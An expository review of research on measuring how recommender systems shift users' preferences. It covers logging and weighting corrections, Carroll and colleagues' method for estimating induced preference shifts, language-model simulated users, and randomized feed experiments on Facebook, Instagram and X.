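The simplest remedy is for platforms to log what they show as well as what people click, so that models can compare each click with the alternatives the user saw. According to earlier research reviewed in *Unified Slate and Top-k User Modeling Under the Mixed Multinomial Logit Model* (2026), this reduces the bias from showing some items more than others. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) describes a way to check such models. The test simulates two sets of choices from the same preferences, with 25 items appearing about twice as often in one set as in the other. A sound model should infer the same preferences from both sets.

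Logging mainly requires storage, but it works only if the log captures the real menu. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) tested this on six months of records from a news app with 1,583 user profiles. When the app had logged a recommendation list for the day, the list contained the article a user clicked only 11.3% of the time, compared with the 9.1% predicted from other articles available on the same dates. Users reached many articles through headlines, category tabs, search or notifications. Even for articles on the list, the log did not record whether the user had scrolled far enough to see them.

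Weighting can correct for menus that depend on people's tastes. The researcher weights each choice by 1 divided by the probability that this person would get this menu. In the pet example, a cat person who saw the menu with the fish had a one in four chance of seeing it, so their choice counts four times. A dog person had a three in four chance, so their choice counts 1⅓ times. Cat people then make up a quarter of the weighted sample, as they do in the population, and the weighted share choosing a dog is the correct 62.5%.

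When Tomlinson and colleagues applied weighting to hotel searches on Expedia, high prices appeared to deter people much less than they had without the weighting. This is probably because Expedia had already picked out hotels that suited each customer, who then chose the cheapest.

Weighting requires every person to have some chance of getting every menu in the analysis. If a feed never shows cooking videos to a football fan, weighting can't show whether the fan has come to like cooking. The researcher also needs all the information about users that the system used to choose the menus. Even companies may not have all of it. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (Merkov, Rohde and colleagues, 2025) shows that routine engineering, such as condensing user data or splitting a recommender into modules, can discard relevant information and bring the bias back.

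### Random menus and repeated menus

Choosing some recommendations at random removes the need to guess those probabilities. Netflix already builds random variation into its recommendations to learn from users' responses, and *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) used that variation. Its model adds a bonus to a title's utility when the title appears in a prominent place on the homepage. The paper compared how likely people were to watch a title Netflix had recommended to them with how likely an average user was to watch it without a recommendation. Existing taste explained 51.3% of the difference. Another 41.9% came from aiming recommendations at people who responded strongly to them, and 6.8% from the effect of showing a title to anyone.

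A separate five-week experiment, with about a million users in each of eight groups, supported the model's predictions of which titles people would switch to. But the model infers a person's current taste from everything they have watched, including titles they found through earlier recommendations. It separates taste from today's menu, so its estimate of taste still includes any shift that past menus caused.

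Randomizing a whole feed can make people use a platform less. Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, worked with an Indian video and image platform. From February to December 2023, the platform showed about two million users randomly chosen posts. In the first month, these users spent 35% less time on the platform than the control group. They saw 27% fewer toxic posts but were 18% more likely to share the ones they saw. Clicks and shares from such a feed are easier to interpret, but users who had previously seen the most toxic posts cut their use the most, which can distort later comparisons.

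Platforms can limit the harm from randomization by doing less of it. *Online Matching* (2023) describes a video recommender that tried out new videos on 1% to 2% of traffic, which reduced satisfied engagement on that traffic by less than 0.2%. *Causal Transfer Random Forest* (2020) reports that Microsoft's Bing fully randomized the ads on some search pages but kept this below 1% of traffic because it greatly harmed the user experience. Outside researchers can use *KuaiRand* (2022), a public dataset that includes users' responses to randomly shown videos.

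A more direct way to look for drift is to show people the same menu again months later. This would have revealed that the film viewer had lost four of five tastes, even though average satisfaction hadn't changed. A laboratory study, *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024), gave participants 15 menus five times each, with the first and last rounds in identical order, so a difference between those rounds can't come from the menus.

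Tastes can shift measurably even within one sitting. In *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) had online workers read and rate comics from five series. Two of the groups read the same number of comics from each series, but in a different order. After less than 30 minutes, their average ratings of one series differed by 0.57 points on a nine-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.84). Boredom could explain the difference, so it's not evidence of a lasting change.

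Repeating a menu after a year is difficult because people remember videos they have seen, and news goes stale. Researchers could instead prepare two comparable menus, A and B. Half the participants would see A in January and B in December, and the other half would see them in the reverse order. This takes participants some time and assumes that both menus age equally well. It also shows only that tastes changed, so researchers would still need a control group to attribute the change to the system.

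### Measuring away from the platform

Surveys and browsing records from outside the platform don't depend on its menus, but they can be biased by who takes part. Kalra's first survey, sent over WhatsApp, got few responses despite generous incentives, and later telephone surveys reached a response rate of about 40%. If the people whose attitudes changed most were less willing to answer, the survey would understate the effect. Among those who answered, political attitudes were indistinguishable between the random and personalized feeds, and Kalra could rule out differences of 5 percentage points or more. In the survey, the users who cut back most were also spending more time on other platforms, where they may have been seeing similar posts.

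## Estimating how a user would have changed anyway

Researchers often have no control group to show whether a system changes people's tastes, because it launched for everyone at once or hasn't launched yet. They can instead try to predict how users would have changed without it, using records of people who used other versions. In their 2022 paper on induced preference shifts, Carroll and colleagues develop a method for doing this with recommender systems and test it on simulated users.

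Most earlier simulations used hand-written rules for how preferences change. Carroll and colleagues instead train neural networks to learn how preferences change from logs of what people saw and picked. The thesis *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) discusses another attempt to learn preference change from data, but that attempt deals mainly with causes outside the recommender.

### Hidden preferences that respond to the menu

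At each time step t in the model, the recommender shows a menu sₜ and the user picks an item xₜ from it. A policy π is the rule a recommender uses to choose each menu based on the user's history. The user's preferences uₜ are a list of numbers, one for each feature content can have, and a similar list describes each item. The item's value to the user is uₜ·xₜ, calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results.

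A user's preferences are part of a larger hidden state, which also includes, for example, what the user expects the feed to show next. This state changes after each step in a way that depends on the menu. The researcher sees only the menus and the user's picks.

To get from picks to preferences, Carroll and colleagues use a version of the logit formula:

P(x | sₜ, uₜ) ∝ exp(β uₜ·x), for each item x on the menu

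Here β measures how consistently the user picks the best match. At β = 0, the user is equally likely to pick any item. The method assumes the researcher already knows this formula, including the value of β. Carroll and colleagues argue that it seems too difficult to learn both how people choose and how their preferences change at once from their picks alone.

A network reads the menus and picks up to step t and produces a belief bₜ(u), which gives a probability to each possible set of preferences at the next step. The logs contain no true preferences to train it on, so the training uses the next pick. The belief and the choice formula together give a probability for each item on the next menu, and the network learns by minimizing the cross-entropy loss:

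L = −Σₜ log Σᵤ P(xₜ₊₁ | sₜ₊₁, u) bₜ(u)

Suppose a user is either a sports fan, who would pick a sports video from the next menu 80% of the time, or a news fan, who would pick one 30% of the time. A network that assigns a 60% chance to "sports fan" predicts a sports pick with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60. If the user does pick sports, the loss is −log 0.60, or about 0.51. If the network had assigned "sports fan" a 90% chance, the loss would have been about 0.29. Over many users and menus, training favours estimates of user type that predict picks well.

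### Returning to the start and replaying the history

This network can simulate what existing users would do next under a new policy. The researcher draws a menu from the new policy, simulates the user's choice from it, adds both to the history and repeats. Averaging many runs gives the expected preferences at each later step. But the old system may already have changed these users, and simulating forward from the present would miss that change. To estimate the natural trajectory, the researcher has to start from the beginning of each user's history, which takes two more networks.

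The starting-point network infers a user's initial preferences from later behaviour. It reads steps 1 to T, and its training target is the pick at step 0, which it doesn't see:

L(start) = −log Σᵤ P(x₀ | s₀, u) b(u | steps 1 to T)

After training, the researcher adds the information from the first pick using Bayes' rule:

b(u₀ | steps 0 to T) ∝ P(x₀ | s₀, u₀) × b(u₀ | steps 1 to T)

A user's later behaviour might suggest a 60% chance that they began as a sports fan. If their first pick was a sports video from a menu like the one above, that chance rises to 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.12) = 80%.

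The replay network takes this starting belief and predicts how preferences develop from it. It learns by reconstructing the picks that each user actually made under the old policy:

L(replay) = −Σₜ log Σᵤ P(xₜ₊₁ | sₜ₊₁, u) b(u | starting belief, steps 0 to t)

The researcher then clears the history, keeps the starting belief, and simulates menus and picks under a policy the user never experienced. This produces an estimated trajectory for that particular user under the new policy.

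### The reference policy and the distance

Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would base the natural trajectory on how preferences would develop if people could see and weigh all the available content. Nobody can do that, so they use as their reference policy a recommender that shows random menus, which at least don't respond to the user.

The next step is to measure how far apart the two trajectories are. The table gives invented figures for one user's interest in three topics.

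| | Politics | Music | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Later, under the deployed system | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Later, under the reference policy | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.17 |

A simple distance between two rows is half the sum of the absolute differences:

- Total shift, from the start to the deployed system: ½ (0.20 + 0.10 + 0.10) = 0.20
- Natural shift, from the start to the reference: ½ (0.05 + 0.02 + 0.03) = 0.05
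- Induced shift, from the reference to the deployed system: ½ (0.15 + 0.08 + 0.07) = 0.15

The system has moved 15% of this user's interest from music and cooking to politics. The natural and induced shifts add up to the total here only because both are toward politics. If the user would have drifted away from politics without the system, to (0.45, 0.33, 0.22), the natural shift would still be 0.05, but the induced shift would be 0.25, which is more than the total shift.

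Carroll and colleagues use a different distance, based on the items the user picks under the deployed policy. They score each pick by the preferences the user has and by the preferences the user would have had, and add up the differences:

D = Σₜ E[uₜ(deployed)·xₜ − uₜ(reference)·xₜ]

If 70% of this user's picks are about politics, 20% about music and 10% about cooking, the average pick scores 0.54 by the user's actual preferences and 0.46 by the reference preferences, a difference of 0.08 per step. This measure ignores topics the user no longer picks, and it can be negative. For example, the film viewer who lost four of five tastes watches only crime films by December, and these score 4.2 by December's tastes and 4.4 by January's. If January's tastes are the reference, which Carroll and colleagues offer as a cruder option, the difference is −0.2 and the measure would not detect the loss.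 A distance that covers every topic is safer for detecting drift, and Carroll and colleagues say that other distances could easily replace theirs.

### How well it worked on simulated users

Real users' preferences are never visible, so Carroll and colleagues simulated users whose preferences they could check. These users gradually adopted tastes their feeds made convenient. The researchers generated 10,000 histories of 10 steps each, 7,500 for training and 2,500 for testing.

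The researchers compared their networks with an oracle that knew the exact rules by which the users' preferences changed. The oracle still had to infer each user's preferences from their picks, so its performance is an upper limit for the networks. The networks predicted the next step's preferences about as well as the oracle, and their estimates of initial preferences were only slightly worse. Moderate errors in β did little harm, but larger ones worsened the results. When the researchers simulated 1,000 users under the random recommender, the predicted spread of preferences resembled the true one.

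The replay network was less accurate than the others. Carroll and colleagues say this is probably because its starting beliefs are approximate and it has to predict behaviour under a policy unlike the one that produced the training data. It also starts with only the user's initial preferences, not the rest of the hidden state.

The error matters most when estimating the size of a shift. Carroll and colleagues trained one recommender to maximize long-term engagement and another to do the same with a penalty for shifting users' preferences. The table shows the distance D from the natural trajectory, calculated from their reported scores.

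| Recommender | True distance | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for long-term engagement | 8.58 | 3.53 |
| Also penalized for shifts | 0.71 | 1.54 |

Carroll and colleagues emphasize that the networks ranked the two recommenders correctly. But the networks estimated the large shift at less than half its actual size and the small one at more than double. Estimates of this quality could help a company choose between two designs, but they couldn't show how much either had changed people.

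The test was also easier than a real one would be. About 40% of the menus in the simulated logs were exactly what the random recommender would have shown, so the networks had plenty of data on the reference policy. On a real platform, hardly anyone has used a random feed. Real users also have beliefs about the world that affect their tastes, and Carroll and colleagues expect that capturing these beliefs could take much more data and greater variety in it.

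### What clicks cannot settle

Different beliefs about a user can lead to the same predicted clicks. In the sports example, the network assigned a 60% probability to the user being a sports fan and predicted a sports pick with probability 0.60. A network that assigned 100% probability to the user being a mild sports fan, who picks sports 60% of the time from that menu, would have had the same loss. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the correct belief may be unidentifiable for this reason, although this problem caused little trouble in their simulation.

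The choice formula raises a similar problem. Because β multiplies preferences, a user who clicks on politics more consistently over time may have come to care more about it, or may just be choosing less haphazardly. The simulation avoided this ambiguity by fixing the overall strength of preferences and supplying β. With real logs, a researcher could compare several choice formulas and keep the one that best predicts new picks. Wrong formulas predicted picks less well in the simulation, but this comparison cannot distinguish between formulas that predict equally well.

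Drift also raises a question that economists studying repeat purchases have faced for decades, which is whether a past choice changed a person's taste or only reflected it. A person who watches three crime films in a row may have acquired the taste from the first film, or may have liked crime films all along. Choice-set confounding makes it harder to tell which, since a recommender shows crime films mostly to people who already like them. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, point out that when predictions improve, the system may have learned about its users, the users may have changed, or the system may have led them to behave in ways that suit its objective.

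Mathematical results can narrow the gap under extra assumptions. *Debiased Model-based Interactive Recommendation* (2024) proves that hidden preferences can be recovered from logs if, among other conditions, users' social networks vary enough. With three hidden preference variables, the theorem requires seven different network structures, and even then it recovers each variable only up to an unknown transformation of its scale. A researcher could tell that a preference had changed, but the size of the change, such as the 0.15 in the example, would depend on an arbitrary choice of scale.

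### Which trajectory counts as natural

The random recommender is one possible reference. Suppose the user in the example would have reached (0.62, 0.24, 0.14) on a feed that showed posts from followed accounts in chronological order. The induced shift is 0.08 when measured against that feed, compared with 0.15 against the random recommender. Both figures are correct, and the choice of reference depends on the question. A parent deciding whether a child should have the app needs a comparison with no app, while a regulator examining one ranking change needs a comparison with the previous version.

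A random feed is also very different from having no system, because it still shows users whatever people have uploaded. If half of the uploads are celebrity gossip, about half of the feed will be too. Many people would probably stop using a random feed, judging by the drop in use on the Indian platform that gave users random posts. In a simulation, the researcher can keep everyone scrolling, but the resulting trajectory describes a user who tolerates a feed that many real people would abandon.

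In their 2024 paper on changing and influenceable reward functions, Carroll and colleagues define influence more generally, by comparing the range of ways a person's preferences might develop under the system with the range if the system took no action. They concede that "no action" can be hard to specify in practice, and conclude that designers should be especially cautious about influence in such cases. The researcher must also decide what counts as part of the person and what counts as part of the surroundings.

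Calling the reference trajectory "natural" can also suggest that it is the good one. Ashton and Franklin object that people welcome some changes in their tastes, and that causal analysis alone can't distinguish welcome shifts from manipulative ones. One of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, and so would welcome a recommender causing that change. They propose asking people about their meta-preferences, or what they would like to prefer, though they admit that a recommender might try to change those too.

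This is a strong objection to penalizing every departure from the natural trajectory. The 2024 paper reaches a similar conclusion, since judging a system by natural preferences means giving up on helping people improve beyond them. It is a weaker objection to the estimate itself, because the shift in the example is 0.15 whether or not the user is glad of it. The value judgement in measurement lies mostly in the choice of reference. Researchers can handle this by stating their choice and reporting results for several references.

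### Checking estimates against real people

No data can show how one user would have changed under another policy, but a randomized holdout can test predictions of the average change. Suppose a platform keeps a random group on the reference policy for a year, and networks trained on everyone else predict that this group will end at (0.55, 0.28, 0.17). If the group actually ends at (0.60, 0.25, 0.15), the natural shift and the induced shift are both 0.10, so the networks' figure of 0.15 was 50% too high. Comparing what the groups pick from identical menus would be better still, because it doesn't depend on the choice formula.

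A correct average doesn't show that the estimates for individuals are right. If a system moves half of its users 0.15 towards politics and the other half 0.15 away, the average stays the same even though every user has changed. Estimation error alone will also look like a small induced shift, because half the summed absolute difference can't be negative. Researchers can gauge the size of this error by computing the distance between two random halves of the holdout, which should be close to zero.

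Where a holdout group exists, it measures the average shift without any networks. A model that passes the test is therefore useful mainly for policies that nobody has tried, and its accuracy on those policies has not been checked.

Most available randomized data fall well short of such a holdout. *When Category Means Move* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examined the public KuaiRand logs, in which a video app sometimes replaced one video in a user's list with a random one. No user had a fully random feed, so the logs can be used to test predictions of immediate responses but not to find out how users would have changed anyway. For the same 12,472 users and 5,486 videos, people watched an average of 13% of a video inserted at random and 34% of one shown in the usual way. Separate corrections for each content category, based on nine days of random insertions, had an average error of 0.025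 in the share watched over the next eight days, compared with 0.053 for a single correction across all categories. This is encouraging for calibration over a week or two, but that is a short time for drift.

The Netflix model of Zielnicki and colleagues, fitted to 35 days of viewing by about two million Americans, is the most similar method to the 2022 one that has been applied to real data. The model updates its estimate of a person's tastes as their viewing history grows, and it can simulate other recommenders. It predicts that viewing would fall by 16% with random recommendations and by 12% if everyone were shown the most popular titles. Its predictions of which titles people would switch to correlated at 0.86 with the results of the five-week experiment.

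That is much better validation than simulated users can provide, but it covers only immediate choices. Zielnicki and colleagues say they are more interested in modelling how preferences evolve than in separating the effects of past viewing from tastes people already had. Measuring an induced shift requires that separation. They also expect people to trust a worse recommender less, an effect their simulations leave out.

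Better logging would help. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) proposes recording each item shown together with another the system could have shown instead, and the relative probability of the two. Researchers can use these records to estimate average effects even when hidden traits influence both what people like and what they might be shown. The estimated effect of a feature includes the effects of whatever tends to accompany it, so if a system's political videos are also its angriest, the estimated effect of politics includes the effect of anger. To study slow changes, researchers would have to measure outcomes months after the exposure.

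*Incremental Recommendation via Causal Models* (2026) considers a music fan who checks an artist's new releases every week and would have played the new album without a recommendation. Streaming platforms can learn about such behaviour from data on people for whom they withheld a recommendation, but models rarely include these data. Including them made the paper's predictions better calibrated. The outcome was again whether people streamed something, rather than what they came to like.

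### Language models as simulated users

Several groups have replaced the learned user model with a language model that simulates the user. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) gives each simulated user a base profile, a second profile that changes over time, and a memory of everything the user has chosen. At intervals, the language model uses this history to revise the second profile. A researcher can run the same simulated user from the same starting point under two recommenders and observe both trajectories, which is impossible with a human.

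It is hard to know whether simulated people change as real ones do. In *SimUSER* (2025), a recommender showed 50 simulated users only action and horror films. After more than 20 pages of recommendations, they tended to rate those genres higher and very different genres lower. This matches the well-known finding that exposure increases liking. However, language models' training data includes a lot of writing about that finding, so the simulated users may just be reproducing it. The paper calls for further validation.

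Simulated users may change more slowly than real people. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) tracked the topics that interested real and synthetic users over three months. Real users' interests drifted at an average rate of 0.63 on the paper's measure, compared with 0.17 for the synthetic users, whose changes were also more abrupt. The synthetic users came from a separate dataset built to simulate long-term memory, so part of the gap may reflect differences between the datasets. If simulated users do change this slowly, studies that use them will underestimate both natural changes and those caused by AI systems.

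Simulated users' tastes can also change for reasons unrelated to the recommender. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences*, found that making simulated users more active led them to choose items that didn't match their stated tastes in order to keep browsing. Their satisfaction scores rose with the number of pages they viewed, despite the mismatch. In a study of drift, this would make heavy use appear to broaden people's tastes.

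*SimAI* (2026) builds simulated users from psychological models and likewise concludes that they still need validation against records of real people over time. One test could give a simulator the first month of records from people in a randomized experiment, have it simulate a year under each version of the system, and compare the simulated difference between the groups with the real one.

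## Changing the feed on Facebook, Instagram and X

Between 2020 and 2024, three teams changed the feeds of randomly chosen users and then asked them about politics. One team studied Facebook and Instagram, and the other two studied X (formerly Twitter). Their main results seem inconsistent, partly because some of the experiments removed something from people's feeds while others added something.

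### Three months without ranking

Before the 2020 US election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics on a series of experiments that used data Meta provided. In one, which Guess and colleagues published in *Science* in 2023, randomly chosen users got a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, while a control group kept the usual ranked feed. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020.

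According to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023), the researchers recruited participants through invitations at the top of people's feeds in August 2020. Those who accepted agreed to five surveys and to tracking of what they did on and off the platforms. In a companion experiment that removed reshared posts, 193,880 people took part, only 1.3% of those who saw the invitation. Its control group spent 73% more time on Facebook each day than the average monthly user in the US. The researchers weighted their results to represent users more broadly, but weighting can't correct for unrecorded traits.

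The chronological feed substantially changed what people saw on Facebook. The share of content from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1%, and the share from opposing sources fell from 20.7% to 18.7%. UT Austin's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (2023) reports that content from moderate friends and sources with mixed audiences increased. Exposure to uncivil content fell by almost half, while the share from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds. People also spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram, and Iyer reports that they spent 36% more on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube.

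Guess and colleagues had predicted that the chronological feed would reduce affective polarization, which is hostility toward the opposing party, and issue polarization, which is disagreement between the parties' supporters over policy. They found no significant reduction in either, and no significant differences in knowledge of the election or in turnout. In one companion experiment, removing reshares lowered the proportion of untrustworthy news from 6.2% to 2.5%. Another reduced exposure to like-minded sources by about a third. Neither had a measurable effect on polarization.

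The researchers suggested that three months might be too short. They also noted that participants' friends still had ranked feeds, which could affect what those friends shared. This is a problem for any experiment that randomizes individuals on a social network. If ranking promotes angry posts, for example, politicians may write more of them, and people with chronological feeds will see those posts too. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that randomized trials suit outcomes that are independent from person to person, but are poorly suited to finding what causes polarization across a society.

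### A control group whose feed changed

The main dispute about the experiment concerns the control group. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking around the election to make untrustworthy news less visible. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes. Using a separate Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by around 24% between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021.

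Guess and colleagues reported that untrustworthy content made up a 40.9% smaller share of the ranked feed than of the chronological one. In a rough calculation with the chronological share set at 100, the ranked share was 59. If the emergency changes lowered the ranked share by 24% throughout the experiment, it would have been 59 / 0.76 = 78 without them, and the gap would have been 22%. But only about 50 of the experiment's 90 days came after the election. If the changes lowered the ranked share only on those days, it would have been about 68 without them, and the gap would have been 32%.

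On these figures, Facebook's ordinary ranking would still have shown less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, though by a smaller margin. The two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently, so the calculation is only approximate. Bagchi and colleagues note that a surge of election misinformation may have hidden part of the effect of Meta's changes, in which case 24% is too low.

Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reports that the original researchers agreed their results apply to the ranking Facebook used at the time, but said their paper had already acknowledged this limit and its overall conclusions stand. Meta said it had been open about the emergency measures. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said Facebook had announced them publicly but the researchers had not discussed them widely.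 *Science* published an editorial because its editors wanted a more prominent caveat than a published letter, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

The reply is right that randomization still makes the comparison fair, but the comparison is with a feed that Meta ranked with unusual caution for part of the study. The objection most weakens the finding about misinformation, because Bagchi and colleagues have data on that. For attitudes, it only raises the possibility that ordinary ranking would have polarized people more than the emergency version did. The experiment can't test this, because no group kept the ordinary version after the election.

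### Years of exposure before the first day

Even with a stable control group, the experiment would have had trouble detecting drift that happened before it began. Most participants had presumably been using ranked feeds long before September 2020, and drift that both groups share cancels out of the comparison unless it fades once the ranking stops.

Suppose years of ranked feeds had shifted users by 0.30 SD, and the shift had stopped growing because each week's added effect only replaced what wore off. One group now switches to a chronological feed, which removes the added effect, while the other keeps the ranked feed. The table shows the difference between the groups after 13 weeks.

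| Share of the shift that wears off each week | Difference after 13 weeks |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.22 SD |
| 1% | 0.04 SD |
| None | 0 |

The feed had the same total influence in all three cases. A null result after three months is therefore good evidence against a large effect that fades quickly, but weak evidence against one that lasts. To measure a lasting effect, researchers need to add exposure to the feed for people who have had little of it.

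### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues found such people on X for *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). In 2023, X users could choose between two feeds. "For you" was algorithmic and added posts from accounts they didn't follow, while "Following" showed only posts from accounts they followed, in chronological order. "For you" was the default, but 24% of participants were using "Following" when the study began.

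The researchers recruited active US users of X through the polling company YouGov in July 2023 and paid them to use a randomly assigned feed, either chronological or algorithmic, for about seven weeks. The study contains two experiments, one comparing chronological users who switched to the algorithmic feed with those who didn't switch, and the other comparing algorithmic users who switched to the chronological feed with those who didn't. The researchers didn't need X's help because any user could change the feed setting.

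A total of 4,965 people completed the final survey. The table shows selected results for the four groups. The bottom row covers only participants who shared their X account names.

| | Chronological throughout | Switched to algorithmic | Algorithmic throughout | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 626 | 580 | 1,918 | 1,841 |
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
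| Considered the investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Negative toward Ukraine's president, Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on moved people's policy priorities in a conservative direction by 0.11 SD, their views of the criminal investigations into Donald Trump by 0.08 SD and their views on the war in Ukraine by 0.12 SD. An index of all these questions moved by 0.12 SD (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). If the effect were reversible within seven weeks, switching the algorithm off would have moved the index by about −0.12 SD, but the estimate was +0.02 SD, which is indistinguishable from zero.

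A small sample can't explain this null result, since the switching-off experiment was three times the size of the switching-on experiment. The reported figures imply a minimum detectable effect of about 0.06 SD for switching off and 0.12 SD for switching on. The effect of switching on was only just large enough to detect reliably, so its exact size is uncertain.

All of these are intention-to-treat effects, which compare people by the feed they were told to use. About 85% said they had mostly or always kept to it. If the other 15% in each group used the opposite feed, the effect on the overall index of actually using the algorithm would be closer to 0.18 SD. Around 22% of people dropped out before the final survey, and the rate was almost the same for both feeds. People who had to switch were slightly more likely to drop out, but Gauthier and colleagues calculated how much selective dropout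 could have distorted the results and concluded that it did not explain them.

Neither switch affected party identification or affective polarization. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that opinions on current issues change faster than political identities, which may take much longer than a few weeks to shift. The changes in opinion seem to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to test this properly.

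In PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026), Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, describes effects of 0.08 to 0.12 SD as small by the usual conventions, but notes that they appeared after seven weeks, while people have used algorithmic feeds for years. Scaling the effect up in proportion to time would be a mistake. In the table, people who had just switched to the algorithm held much the same views as people who had been using it all along, as one would expect if the effect levelled off quickly. This is only weak evidence, because the two groups had originally chosen different feeds and may always have differed.

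### The accounts people kept

Gauthier and colleagues propose that the effect lasts because the algorithm changes whom people follow. They used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts in some participants' feeds under both settings. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, posts by political activists were 27% more common, and posts by news organizations were 58% less common.

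People who switched the algorithm on also began to follow more conservative accounts, particularly those of activists, whose posts would then appear in a chronological feed too. After seven weeks on the algorithm, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. The two groups' chronological feeds had not differed in this way before the experiment. People who switched the algorithm off did not noticeably change the mix of accounts they followed, so if the algorithm had originally led them to some of those accounts, they would have kept seeing the posts.

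The first half of this explanation has good support, though from small samples. Only 556 of the people who started on the chronological feed shared their account names, and 599 people from all four groups recorded their feeds at the end. The second half is an inference, because the researchers did not observe how long-term users of the algorithmic feed came to follow their accounts, and nobody in the study switched the algorithm on and then off again.

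The asymmetry could also arise because the two experiments involved different kinds of people. Chronological users were slightly older, more often white and more likely to have a degree, and they used X more for news. Reweighting the groups to match on such characteristics made little difference. But people who change a default setting may also react differently to a new feed, and Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

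The shift in opinions may also have lasted only because the accounts participants followed kept supplying similar posts, rather than because the participants themselves had changed. Researchers could test this by restoring some participants' old list of followed accounts when the algorithm is switched off. If their opinions then drifted back while other participants' did not, the accounts were sustaining the shift.

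### What removal can show about exposure

The X results matter for any study that takes a system away from its users and treats the change as the effect of having it. Let E be the shift that exposure caused, and let p be the share of it that remains when the study ends. Then:

effect of adding exposure = E

effect of removing exposure = −(1 − p) × E

If none of the effect remains after removal, p is 0 and the effect of removal is equal and opposite to E. If all of it remains, p is 1 and removal has no effect, however large E was. A removal study can't estimate E and p separately, so it can't distinguish a system that never influenced anyone from one whose influence is permanent.

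On X, the switching-off estimate is compatible with a reversal of at most about 0.03 SD. With an E of 0.12 SD, at least three-quarters of the shift would have remained after seven weeks. This assumes that the algorithm had affected long-term users as much as it affected new ones. If E were actually 0.04 SD, the bottom of its confidence interval, about two-thirds of the shift could have worn off.

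Removal studies do not always understate the effect of exposure, because their results can also include reactions to the removal itself. People may be annoyed at losing a familiar feed or may fill the time with another app, as the Facebook and Instagram users did with TikTok and YouTube. Studies that add exposure need people who have so far avoided the system, and such people become rarer and less typical as the system spreads. A stronger design would recruit light users, add the exposure, and then remove it from a random half of them. Adding the exposure would estimate E and removing it would estimate p, in the same kind of person.

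Gauthier and colleagues think their mechanism may explain why the Meta experiment found no effect on attitudes, while some deactivation experiments, which randomly assign users to stop using a platform, did find political effects. Deactivation cuts people off from the accounts they follow as well as from the ranking. Deactivating Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarization. A 2020 study in which people stopped using Facebook or Instagram for six weeks found a drop in self-reported net votes for Trump, but the drop did not meet the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is plausible for Facebook, but nobody has run the opposite experiment there, switching ranking on for people who had been using Facebook without it.

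### Re-ranking hostile posts in the browser

Switching a whole algorithm on or off changes many things at once. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) describes an experiment that changed the ranking of only one kind of content on X, without the company's cooperation. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their "For you" feed and sent it to a server, where a language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and support for political violence. The server treated a post as hostile if it had at least four of the eight, and re-ranked the feed before the participant saw it.

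The study took place in the summer of 2024 and lasted ten days, with three days of normal use followed by seven days of altered feeds. It consisted of two parallel experiments, each with its own control group:

- In the first, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91%.
- In the second, with 529 people, it inserted an average of 11 extra hostile posts a day, taken from other participants' feeds, which raised exposure by 23%.

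On the day after the experiment ended, participants rated their feelings toward the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who had seen more were 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Short surveys inside the feed gave similar results. About three-quarters of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X, so probably few gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

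Unlike in the other X study, removing content had an effect here, and it appeared within a week. This fits the table on fading, since the effect of removing an influence appears quickly when that influence wears off quickly. The emotional results also suggest quick fading. People felt less angry and sad while using a feed with fewer hostile posts, but the final survey found no significant difference in the emotions they associated with social media over the week.

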